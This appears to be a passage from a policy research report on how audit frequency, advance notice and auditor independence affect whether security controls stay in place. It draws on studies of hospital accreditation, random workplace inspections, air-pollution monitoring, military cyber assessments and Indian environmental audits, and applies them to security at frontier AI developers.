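Reviews of the wider literature haven't settled the question. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), most studies of performance measures reported a benefit, but the only randomised trial found little or no benefit, and the reviewers rated its quality as only fair. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025) found 14 usable studies of JCI accreditation, which were too varied to combine into one estimate. Only four used interrupted time series, and three of those were the Abu Dhabi studies. The review also excluded any study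 that included non-accredited hospitals, so it couldn't provide the comparison with such hospitals that the Abu Dhabi studies lack.

The Abu Dhabi and Mexican results conflict less than they seem to, because Devkaran and O'Farrell mostly measured whether staff completed required tasks, while Gutiérrez and colleagues mostly measured patient outcomes. The death rate in Abu Dhabi did not change significantly either. Accreditation may well get staff to complete more checks without those checks saving many lives.

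### Inspections drawn by lot

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can make inspections look useless or harmful, because inspectors tend to go where people are getting hurt. Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably remove this bias. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a plan for a later trial of American workplace inspections, warns that even studies with matched comparison groups can be highly inaccurate.

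California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces to inspect at random, which removes most of the selection bias. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspections took place between 1996 and 2006, according to the Daily Herald. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims from four years before each inspection to four years after.

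Inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no loss of jobs or sales.

This is the best evidence in any of these fields that one visit can have a lasting effect, because the researchers followed injuries for years rather than weeks. Injury claims are also a fairly demanding measure, because an employer can't reduce them by tidying up for a day, though some employers may discourage workers from claiming. But we can't tell from the claims which precautions lasted. If an employer fitted guards to machines, the benefit could have continued for years with little further effort, even if procedures that needed daily attention had lapsed.

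Brazil has used a lottery to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money, and some were chosen more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that had been audited before with those on their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. According to the paper's model, officials were mostly responding to the legal and other consequences of getting caught, rather than to the risk of losing an election.

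### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to judge whether counties meet national limits on particles in the air. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors run only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes each year's calendar in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around air monitors that run one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings were close to the limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good.

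An innocent explanation for the gap is hard to find, because almost nothing else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor that ran every sixth day had shut down permanently.

Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. Cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in places with many makers of wood products. That industry is dirty and often runs below full capacity, so it can presumably slow down for a day. The 1.6 per cent average therefore combines many places where nobody changed anything with some where people had a reason and a way to pollute less.

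Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity, but it would cost more. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitor cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Zou estimates that the one-day-in-six schedule saves about $12 million a year in total.

More frequent measurement helps only if the monitor stays on. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs that someone was choosing when to shut them down. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Federal overseers at Y-12 had a similar weakness because they relied on data the contractor controlled.

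### Why did some improvements last?

Penalties can't fully explain the difference in results. California's inspectors and the EPA can both impose them, yet injuries were lower over several years in the California case, while pollution came back the next day in the EPA case. In Mexico, the prospect of money seems to have encouraged some hospitals to borrow what they needed to pass.

How easily people can reverse an improvement probably matters more. A factory can cut production one day and restore it the next, but it has little to gain from removing a machine guard it has already paid for. Hospital paperwork falls in between, because filling in forms takes time with every patient, but staff who have learned to do it may continue out of habit.

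The timing of inspections may also matter. A county knows a year ahead which days will count, whereas an employer or mayor chosen by lottery can't prepare for a known date and must follow the rules all the time or risk being caught. But none of these studies compared predictable and random visits within the same field, so they can't separate the effect of surprise from other differences between fields such as hospitals and sawmills.

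Publicity is a less convincing explanation. Mexican hospitals' accreditation status was public, but Gutiérrez and colleagues note that it was not promoted much to patients, who were unlikely to choose a hospital on that basis. Publishing results helps only if someone who reads them can act on them, and in Brazil that seems to have been mainly the courts.

The estimated benefit also varies with how well the researchers could rule out other causes. The largest improvement, 20 points, comes from one hospital with no comparison group. The studies in California and Brazil, which used random selection, found improvements of 8 or 9 per cent. That is enough to make a visit worthwhile, but most of the injuries and corruption continued.

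### How far does this carry over to security?

These studies are most useful as evidence about how people behave when they expect an inspection. Staff at a company that guards secrets probably respond to that expectation much as nurses or factory managers do.

In security too, how long an improvement lasts should depend largely on how easily people can undo it. Cleaning up an access list for an audit is easy to undo, like slowing down a factory for a day. Removing the USB ports from computers is harder to undo, more like fitting a machine guard, so an audit that gets the ports removed is more likely to have a lasting effect, whether or not the auditors return.

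The size of the benefit carries over to security much less well. Preventing 9 per cent of injuries helps the workers who would have been hurt, even if the rest still happen. But an attacker needs only one way in, so closing 9 per cent of the openings may achieve nothing if the attacker moves to another, or a great deal if the remaining ones are much harder to use.

How much protection an improvement like the second Abu Dhabi hospital's would give depends on how the defences are laid out. Suppose an organisation has 20 independent controls, each of which works 89.2 per cent of the time, the hospital's level before its first survey. All 20 work at once about 10 per cent of the time. If each works 97.4 per cent of the time, the level after the third survey, all 20 work at once 59 per cent of the time. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who needs only one failed control and can wait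 will still find one.

If an attack succeeds only when three particular controls have all failed at once, the same improvement reduces its chance of success from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 57,000. Audits that raise average compliance therefore help far more where defences are layered. But real controls often fail together. A budget cut or a change of contractor can weaken all three in the same month, which makes the true chance of success higher than these figures.

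Brief lapses also matter more in security. One dirty day adds a little to a year's pollution, and Zou's gap of 1.6 per cent would be a modest problem if it were the only one. But an intruder who copies model weights on a single unwatched day has them permanently. The intruder may also know the audit schedule, or be an insider who helped prepare for the audit.

Managers in these other fields also have a better chance of noticing that standards are slipping, because they see infections in hospitals and injuries in factories. Security breaches are too rare and too easily missed to give the same warning, so controls might decay faster between security audits than compliance did in Abu Dhabi, although no controlled study has measured this.

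A trial like California's would also be hard to run with breaches as the outcome. If 5 per cent of organisations would otherwise suffer a serious breach in a year, and audits prevented 9.4 per cent of those breaches, researchers would need about 32,000 organisations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within the year. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, far too few for such a trial.

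Measuring controls is far more practical than measuring breaches, because many security systems already keep daily records of who has access or when someone last replaced a key. Like Zou's satellite, these systems keep recording when the auditors are away. With a few years of these records, researchers could repeat the Abu Dhabi analysis at a single company, provided the people being audited can't edit them.

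## Does it matter how often auditors come and whether they give notice?

Suppose an organisation relies on 12 controls, each with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year without failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all 12 last the year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent.

How often an attacker would find all 12 working depends on how often someone repairs them. Assume that auditors find and fix every broken control on the day they visit, that nobody fixes anything in between, and that a working control is equally likely to fail on any day. The average share of time during which the whole set works is then

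(1 − e^(−nλT)) / (nλT)

Here n is the number of controls, T is the number of years between audits, and e is the constant, about 2.718. A control with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year has a failure rate, λ, of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 a year. The chance that every control still works t years after an audit is e^(−nλt), and the formula averages that chance over the audit cycle.

| Time between audits | Share of time all 12 controls work | Days a year with at least one broken |
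|---|---|---|
| Two years | 36% | 232 |
| One year | 57% | 158 |
| Three months | 86% | 52 |
| One month | 95% | 19 |
| One week | 99% | 4 |

Under yearly audits, each control works 95 per cent of the time, so the person responsible for it can truthfully report a good record. Yet for 43 per cent of the year, at least one control in the full set is not working.

In Verizon's card data, 28.6 per cent of companies were still fully compliant about nine months after passing an audit. At that rate of decay, the formula gives average compliance of 49 per cent with yearly audits and 82 per cent with quarterly ones, so the example is not unusually pessimistic.

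### Where the formula is too kind, and where it is too harsh

Auditors miss some broken controls. If they catch each one only 70 per cent of the time, the full set of controls works 34 per cent of the time with yearly audits, compared with 57 per cent if they caught everything. With quarterly audits, the figure falls only from 86 to 75 per cent, because the next audit soon has another chance to catch a missed fault. This assumes that every audit has the same chance of catching the fault, whatever earlier audits missed. The yearly network tests at Los Alamos left out some of the weak controls, so running the same tests four times a year would still have missed them.

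Repairs also take time. More than a fifth of DCSA's open findings were over 90 days old. Quarterly auditors at a site that slow would find many of the same controls still broken.

Staff fix many failures between audits, so an audit leads to extra repairs only where they would have missed a failure or left it unfixed. Assuming that nobody fixes anything between audits makes security look worse than it is and audits look more useful than they are.

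The assumption that controls fail independently is also too pessimistic. If all 12 controls always failed together, the full set would work 95 per cent of the time under yearly audits. An organisation with layered defences would benefit little from this, since every layer would be down at once.

How long a set of controls stays intact between audits depends on when failures happen. A set with a 28 per cent chance of surviving the year could be intact for only 28 per cent of the time on average, if all failures come right after the audit, or for nearly all of it, if they come just before the next one. The slump after the hospital survey in Abu Dhabi suggests that some failures come early. If staff drop a tedious task each time the auditors leave, quarterly audits will produce four short bursts of compliance a year instead of one.

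The formula also treats the failure rate, λ, as fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. If people take better care of controls because auditors are coming, λ falls. How far it falls probably depends on whether they know the audit date.

### What surprise costs

Randomly timed audits stop staff from saving their effort for a known date, but they are worse than regularly scheduled audits at finding faults, because some of the gaps between them are long.

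Suppose auditors come once a year on average, with the same chance of a visit every day. About one gap in seven will be longer than two years. If nobody changes their behaviour, all 12 controls are working only 44 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent with fixed yearly audits. To match fixed audits, unpredictable visits would have to cut the failure rate by about 40 per cent, raising each control's chance of lasting a year from 90 to 94 per cent. That seems achievable for a control that fails mainly because people neglect it, but unlikely for one that fails because a certificate expires.

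Auditors could compromise by visiting on one random day in each calendar year. The full set of controls then works 54 per cent of the time even without any deterrence, so most of the drawback disappears. But staff visited in January know they won't be audited again until the following January at the earliest. A few cheap spot checks during the rest of the year would help.

### When theory favours giving notice

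In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared school tests with police efforts to deter speeding and showed that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and how expensive it is to monitor. When learning is hard for students, incentives need to be concentrated by announcing exactly what the test will cover.

The same logic applies to announcing which controls auditors will test. Suppose an organisation has 100 controls and saves $10,000 for each one it neglects, but loses $50,000 for each neglected control the auditors find. If the auditors test 10 at random, neglecting a control costs $5,000 on average, so the organisation saves money by neglecting all 100. If they announce which 10 they will test, it maintains those 10. If they have enough staff to test 30 and keep the selection secret, the expected loss rises to $15,000 per neglected control and the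 organisation maintains all 100. If they announced the 30, it would maintain only those.

This is a problem for overseers with few staff. NNSA's local office at Los Alamos thought it could cover only 15 per cent of the laboratory's facilities. At that coverage, random checks deter neglect only if the penalty is more than about seven times what neglect saves. Announcing which controls will be checked would be a poor solution in security, because an attacker needs only one of the controls that won't be. Raising the penalty makes more sense. In the example, a penalty above $100,000 would protect all 100 controls with only 10 tests.

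*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when inspections should take place. In its model, a firm's quality switches between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see the quality directly, so the firm's income depends on its reputation. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the firm's current quality to everyone.

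If the regulator cares mainly about keeping the firm working hard, the best policy is random inspections, with the same chance of one at every moment regardless of when the last one was. If it cares mainly about information, fixed dates are better, because an inspector who returns too soon learns little. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which receive some safety checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Fixed dates suit these checks because the regulator needs to find hazards, and the airline already has good reasons to avoid a crash.

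When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" during which the regulator doesn't inspect it. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

These results depend on the regulator committing to its policy and on reputation mattering more than fines. Varas and colleagues expect direct payments, or punishing a bad firm with extra inspections, would favour fixed dates. The model fits security only loosely. For example, a weapons laboratory has no customers who read its inspection reports, though the government department that pays its fee does.

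### When neglect leaves a record

In that model, an inspection reveals only the current state, so recent effort can hide earlier neglect. But some security controls leave a record. If a log that staff can't edit shows every month in which nobody reviewed the access list, staff can't make up for missed reviews in the spring by working hard in the autumn. The auditors can then announce the date without losing much of the deterrent.

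Random timing still has one advantage here. A distant audit is less of a threat to someone who neglects a control, because they may suffer a breach and lose the contract before the auditors arrive. If neglect causes such breaches at a rate of b a year, the chance that the contract lasts until an audit T years away is e^(−bT). If b is 1, the chance just after a yearly audit that the next one will come before a breach is 37 per cent. With random audits at the same average gap, the chance is 50 per cent, because some of the visits come early.

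But few neglected controls lead to a serious breach that quickly. If b is 0.1, the two chances are 90.5 and 90.9 per cent, so the advantage is too small to matter.

In research, by contrast, fixed audit dates can be the cheaper way to keep people working. Researchers who work hard may finish before the audit, which saves its cost, while those who neglect the project will still be there to be audited. Security work never finishes, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

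Logs are rarely perfect, and neglect may leave evidence only some of the time. In that case, a second audit a week after a clean one would have little chance of finding anything new, which is another reason to leave a gap between visits. If the evidence disappears once staff start doing the job properly again, they can hide neglect with last-minute effort before an audit they expect, so random visits become much more useful.

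So whether auditors give notice should depend on the control. Notice does little harm when an auditor is examining a tamper-proof record of key changes, but it could ruin a test of whether staff lock the computer racks or how quickly guards answer an alarm.

### Inspections without notice

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of outside assessment at AI developers, says reviews can happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or as random spot checks without notice. It warns that developers who know the schedule may select the documents assessors see or influence how staff behave. It adds that unannounced visits are standard practice in nuclear safeguards, the oversight of food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene.

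Inspectors in these fields use surprise, but that doesn't show how much difference it makes. Varas and colleagues cite a 2003 study of restaurants by Jin and Leslie as evidence that random inspection improves hygiene. That study mainly examined what happened when Los Angeles restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, so it is better evidence that publicity improves hygiene than that surprise does.

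Reviews triggered by particular events could suit security well, because many controls lapse when something changes. For example, a review when Livermore changed contractors might have caught the decline of its guard force sooner. But these reviews depend on the developer telling the assessors that such an event has occurred, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the two sides may disagree about whether it justifies a new review.

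### The Air Force tries to end the rush

The US Air Force had more than 100 inspections. Eglin Air Force Base's *No more redundant inspections* reports that the Air Force's director of inspections said the worst result was the effort units wasted preparing for them at the expense of their mission. RAND found that the inspector general's inspections made up only about a quarter of the inspection burden, so reforming those alone would have left most of it in place.

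In June 2013 the Air Force ordered a new inspection system. Grammel (2013), in *New system aligns mission, inspection readiness*, reported that it was meant to remove the spike in preparation before a visit. During each cycle, the commander of a wing, a large Air Force unit, would run repeated internal inspections, and outside officials would check documents that the wing uploaded about its own compliance. Outsiders would make a final visit at the end. An inspector general quoted in DVIDS's *Unit effectiveness inspection changing way we evaluate readiness* compared the system to a "photo album" rather than a "snapshot". The 512th Airlift Wing's *Air Force changes inspection process* described it as a continuous two-year look at a wing, replacing an inspection every three to four years.

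Spreading the checks over two years makes it harder for a unit to pass by preparing for a single week. But most of the evidence comes from the unit itself, much as the data on security at Y-12 came from its contractor. During the final visit, outsiders can compare the documents with what people do, so the system depends heavily on how closely they look. A later instruction from the Department of the Air Force added a "combat readiness exercise", in which inspectors judge a unit by watching it perform. That would catch problems that uploaded documents are unlikely to reveal.

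Most of the claims that the rush to prepare for inspections had ended came from officers who were introducing the new system. Camm, Werber and colleagues gathered evidence to help design the reform in *Charting the Course for a New Air Force Inspection System*. They published it in July 2013, a month after the order, too early to measure whether units prepared less for visits or stayed readier between them.

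### The Pentagon replaces pass and fail

The Defense Department's networks include more than 15,000 separate networked and cloud environments. For years, the department checked them through Command Cyber Readiness Inspections. DISA's *New cyber assessment program focuses on operational risk* describes these inspections as covering compliance with security orders, network weaknesses, physical security and users' awareness. It also describes an earlier variant of the inspections that put more weight on threats to the mission.

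In March 2024, after a nine-month pilot, the department replaced the inspections with the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment (CORA). JFHQ-DODIN (2024), the military command that defends the networks, described the change as a move from a compliance mindset to one of operational readiness. Assessors concentrate on the boundary between a network and the outside world and the methods attackers commonly use.

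In slides presented that June, JFHQ-DODIN (2024) called the old pass mark "an arbitrary line". CORA uses five levels of risk instead. A weakness linked to one of the command's key indicators of risk goes up one level if it is inside the network and two if it is on the boundary, where a moderate risk becomes very high. Reports also give counts, such as 7 of 9 orders carried out, where the old ones might have used "partial".

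A count of 7 out of 9 makes it easier to see whether a site has slipped since its last assessment, but other changes make relapse harder to detect. An official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program* wanted to be able to change the criteria within days or weeks. That helps against new attacks, but assessments a year apart may then measure different things. Assessors also no longer have to return to a site for an immediate follow-up and can go to one that needs them more. This is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but it may leave nobody from outside to check whether the first site's repairs have lasted.

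John Porter, who ran the inspections directorate, said he wanted people to be "always in an assessment mode". But one of the first units to face CORA seems to have kept the old habit of preparing for a known date. Siemandel (2024), in *Department of Information Management is gearing up for the Cyber Operational Readiness*, reported in April that the Washington Army National Guard was preparing for an assessment in the autumn, with help from a national support team. A failure could have led to the shutdown of its network. Months of such preparation may well produce real repairs.

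There is little evidence about results. In June 2024 the command's leader, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, told a conference that security was already improving, MeriTalk reported. But CORA was his own programme and was then less than four months old. He also admitted that it had had a bumpy start and that the assessors had not had enough training.

The department also did not consistently fix the vulnerabilities its own red teams had discovered, according to a follow-up audit by its inspector general, as MeriTalk reported. One reason was that it did not give repairs enough priority when allocating resources. More frequent assessments would not solve this problem, because finding the same vulnerability every month does not shorten the time it stays open.

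### Monitoring that never leaves

Automated monitoring seems to avoid the question of timing because it runs continuously, which leaves no scheduled or surprise visit to prepare for. Nicholas DePatto, a Pentagon inspector, described the ideal to GovCIO Media & Research as an assessment that happens "without you even knowing you're being assessed".

When hackers breached Microsoft in 2023, FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, required cloud companies to scan their systems for known weaknesses every month. It also required a yearly outside assessment, which covered only a selection of controls. Companies generally had 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness and 180 days to fix a low-risk one, so a known weakness could stay open for half a year despite monthly scans.

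Scanners also detect only some kinds of failure, so an organization can get a perfect score for its settings while its staff have bad habits. A scan for missing software updates would not normally flag an old signing key that still works. A scan that confirms two-step login is switched on doesn't show whether two colleagues share a login, or whether anyone reads the alerts.

Even partial monitoring is valuable if audits cover the rest. Suppose automated checks catch failures in 8 of the 12 controls immediately, while auditors test the other 4 once a year. If repairs are prompt, all 12 are working together 82 per cent of the time, almost as often as with quarterly audits of the full set. Auditing those 4 controls every quarter raises the figure to 95 per cent.

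Human auditors should therefore spend less time on settings that a computer can check every hour and more on what staff do. They also need to test the monitor itself, because a broken one may report nothing, as Equifax's traffic-inspection device did for months. The Pentagon intends to use CORA for this purpose. Charles Wille, another official there, said assessors could check whether the department's monitoring tools "are telling us the truth" by comparing their results with what an assessment finds.

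### Cost and fatigue

The benefit of each extra audit falls quickly. In the example, moving from yearly to quarterly audits adds three audits a year, each of which prevents about 35 days with something broken. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds eight more, each of which prevents about 4 days. A full monthly audit by outsiders would rarely be worth the money, but a monthly automated check might cost almost nothing.

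Auditors can also spread the same work over the year by testing a different 3 of the 12 controls each quarter. All 12 controls then work about 53 per cent of the time, slightly less than with one big audit. But the chance that they are all working at the worst point of the cycle rises from 28 to 45 per cent, which matters if an attacker can choose when to strike. Auditors would have to arrange more visits, though each would be shorter.

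Audits also take up the time of the people who maintain the controls, and may use up some of their limited tolerance for security tasks. In the simple formula, quarterly audits are worse than yearly ones only if this extra burden more than quadruples the failure rate, cutting each control's chance of lasting a year from 90 per cent to less than 66 per cent. Fatigue on that scale seems unlikely if the auditors are competent. It is more plausible where several sets of auditors ask for the same documents in different formats, as in the Air Force's old system, and find little that staff didn't already know.

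Surprise visits can be especially disruptive. Guards who don't expect a mock attack might respond with live ammunition, and an auditor who arrives unannounced at a classified site may lack the clearance to enter. Organisers can solve both problems by telling a few people who don't run the controls under test. This keeps most of the surprise, as long as they tell no one else.

### When the inspectors stop coming

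Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire in July 2023. Under that programme, federal inspectors had checked security at plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. After the lapse, the government could no longer require those plants to follow their security plans or let inspectors in.

It is hard to tell how this affected security, even though inspections stopped everywhere at once, a test that the weapons laboratories could never provide. The inspections were also the government's main way of measuring security at the plants, so the number of recorded failures was bound to fall when they stopped, whether the controls held or collapsed. Several years without an attack would reveal little either, because attacks on chemical plants were already rare.

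Voluntary visits can fill only part of the gap, since managers who have let security slip are less likely to invite anyone in. Inspectors could get a better test by returning without notice to a random sample of the plants and comparing the results with each plant's last inspection before the lapse. The lapse removed the legal duty as well as the visits, so the comparison would measure the loss of both, but it would still show how much upkeep plants do on their own. In the 12-control example, if nobody repaired anything, the chance of finding all 12 controls intact after two years would be 8 per cent.

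## Can audits be gamed, captured or ignored?

However frequent they are, audits help only if auditors see how controls really work, report it honestly and get someone to act. Staff can cheat on the tests, auditors can soften their reports to please a client, and managers can leave the reported problems unfixed.

### The test in the patrol car

A month after the July 2012 break-in at Y-12, the Energy Department's Office of Health, Safety and Security began a full inspection of the site's security. On 29 August, one of its inspectors noticed a copy of a written test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. A sample of the guards were due to take the test the next day. The questions and answers had already reached many captains, lieutenants and guards, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

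The inspectors had emailed the encrypted test only to "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material in advance, at the company that ran Y-12 and the local federal office, asking them to check it for accuracy. The company forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor who was not a trusted agent, and he sent it to two officers who weren't either. One of them returned comments. He then told the guards' daily planning meeting about a revised set of "job knowledge questions" and emailed the questions to the shift captains so that they could prepare their guards for the inspection. Captains passed the test to lieutenants, and one lieutenant made copies for the guards.

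The supervisors said they had taken the document for a training aid, because the questions looked like those they were already using, and had not noticed the heading that marked it as a test. A company official pointed out that the department's order on trusted agents mentioned mock attacks and similar exercises but not knowledge tests. He said he had handled inspection material in much the same way at another high-security site. (The company later asked the DOE Office of Inspector General to make clear that he had shared tests with guard managers to check them, not with the guards.)

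The inspector general had no direct evidence that anyone meant to cheat, but doubted the denials and did not believe the supervisors had missed the heading. The officer's email warned that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions during an audit. A second copy of the email, which the guard contractor gave to the company running the site, lacked the words about an audit. The officer said he had considered altering the email, decided against it, and then printed the wrong version by mistake. The guard contractor fired him. The inspector general could not tell whether the second copy was an error or a cover-up.

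A federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test, but he said it was not his role to comment on it. The inspectors said they had to ask contractors to check such tests because federal staff at many sites knew too little about guard operations. As a result, a senior contractor official reviewed a test of his own organisation's performance.

The inspector general recommended that the department define when to use trusted agents, mark and protect all messages about tests, and clarify the powers and duties of federal overseers. The inspectors accepted the first two recommendations and began using emails that recipients could not forward. NNSA disagreed with the reasoning behind the third and blamed one contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent role. Stricter handling of tests should be enough if NNSA was right, but if the inspector general was right, inspectors would still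 need the contractor to help write its own tests until federal staff learned more about the work they oversaw.

### Guards who won too often

Nine years earlier, computer simulations had predicted that Y-12's guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks. The guards won all four, which made the site's federal manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two participants had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

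The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, including advance word of which building and wall the attackers would target. They also said managers had kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby for exercises. Some guards had reportedly disabled the laser equipment that registers a "fatal" shot by removing its batteries or smearing its sensors with mud or Vaseline.

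The inspector general found this testimony compelling, but had no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of the guard contractor, whom witnesses had named, denied leaking anything. They said training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable points, which were also the most likely targets in an exercise, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. That could explain why guards seemed to know the target, but it doesn't explain the use of extra guards. A contractor official had acknowledged using extra guards, and the company said it had since introduced procedures to prevent this.

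The manager caught the 2003 leak because he had a prediction to compare with the result. Without a prediction, a leaked test looks like a good performance and can hide a real decline. Auditors should therefore investigate a sudden improvement as readily as a sudden failure. Rerunning the exercise to check the result was expensive at Y-12, where each one cost between $50,000 and $85,000.

Staff can also falsify the records that auditors read. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards at Oak Ridge, the complex that includes Y-12, had signed attendance sheets for refresher training they had not received. An auditor who checked only the sheets would have counted the training as done.

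### When the audited company picks the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The client can hire someone else without offering a bribe or even complaining, and other auditors will notice which audit firms keep their clients.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Safeguards in the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

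A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At those prices, some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half the factories under the usual system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned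 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also had some factories under the usual system back-checked. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. A reading just under the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

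The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest factories. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated drop in average pollution also depends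 partly on a few very dirty factories under the usual system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests the pay change helped. Back-checks alone might achieve little if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient.

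Security auditors could copy most of this design, but they would need to adapt the back-checks. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be checked. But a security auditor with a single large client may write only one report a year, so back-checkers would need to retest a sample of controls within each audit, rather than a sample of audits. They would also need to do so soon after the audit, before innocent changes to the systems could explain a different result.

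### Disputed certificates

ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's independent assessors are also hired and paid by the company they assess. It found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. According to extracts from that investigation in Schneier's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026), an internal government report said poor documentation had left reviewers with a "lack of confidence" in their assessment of the product's overall security. The authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice for federal agencies.

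A ProPublica article about Microsoft's work for the Defense Department quoted a former Microsoft employee who had gone through several FedRAMP accreditations with the assessment firm Kratos and compared Microsoft's role to "leading the witness". Kratos said it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately, which is a narrower question than whether the controls stop an attacker.

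But the way assessors are paid can't fully explain why FedRAMP authorised GCC High, because the government's own reviewers had recognised the problem.

Another dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for security audits. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that a group of anonymous former customers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve disputes the accusations and, according to The American Bazaar, responded that it doesn't issue audit reports and that customers can choose their own auditor. If the allegation is true, a buyer who read only one supplier's report would have had little chance of noticing the copying, because it shows only when someone compares many reports.

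### What should "independent" mean?

In September 2026, several large AI developers signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it audits, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

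Avani Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept outside quality reviews. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules could bring it business and keep out some competitors.

Her complaint about the missing definition still holds, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that her remedies don't go far enough. Auditors there were already qualified and certified, and risked losing the right to work if they filed false reports. Disclosure and accreditation would still leave an AI developer free to choose and pay its auditor. A central fund would change that, and audit firms might not object, since auditors in Gujarat offered to do more audits under the new system than there were factories to assign.

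Random assignment of auditors would be harder for frontier AI developers, because few audit firms are likely to have the necessary skills. A regulator or industry body could at least choose the auditor and set the fee, even with only two or three candidates.

### Turning a finding into a lasting repair

Honest reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed the audit reports it received because it thought they were inaccurate. Factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits, partly on the grounds that the regulator wasn't following them up.

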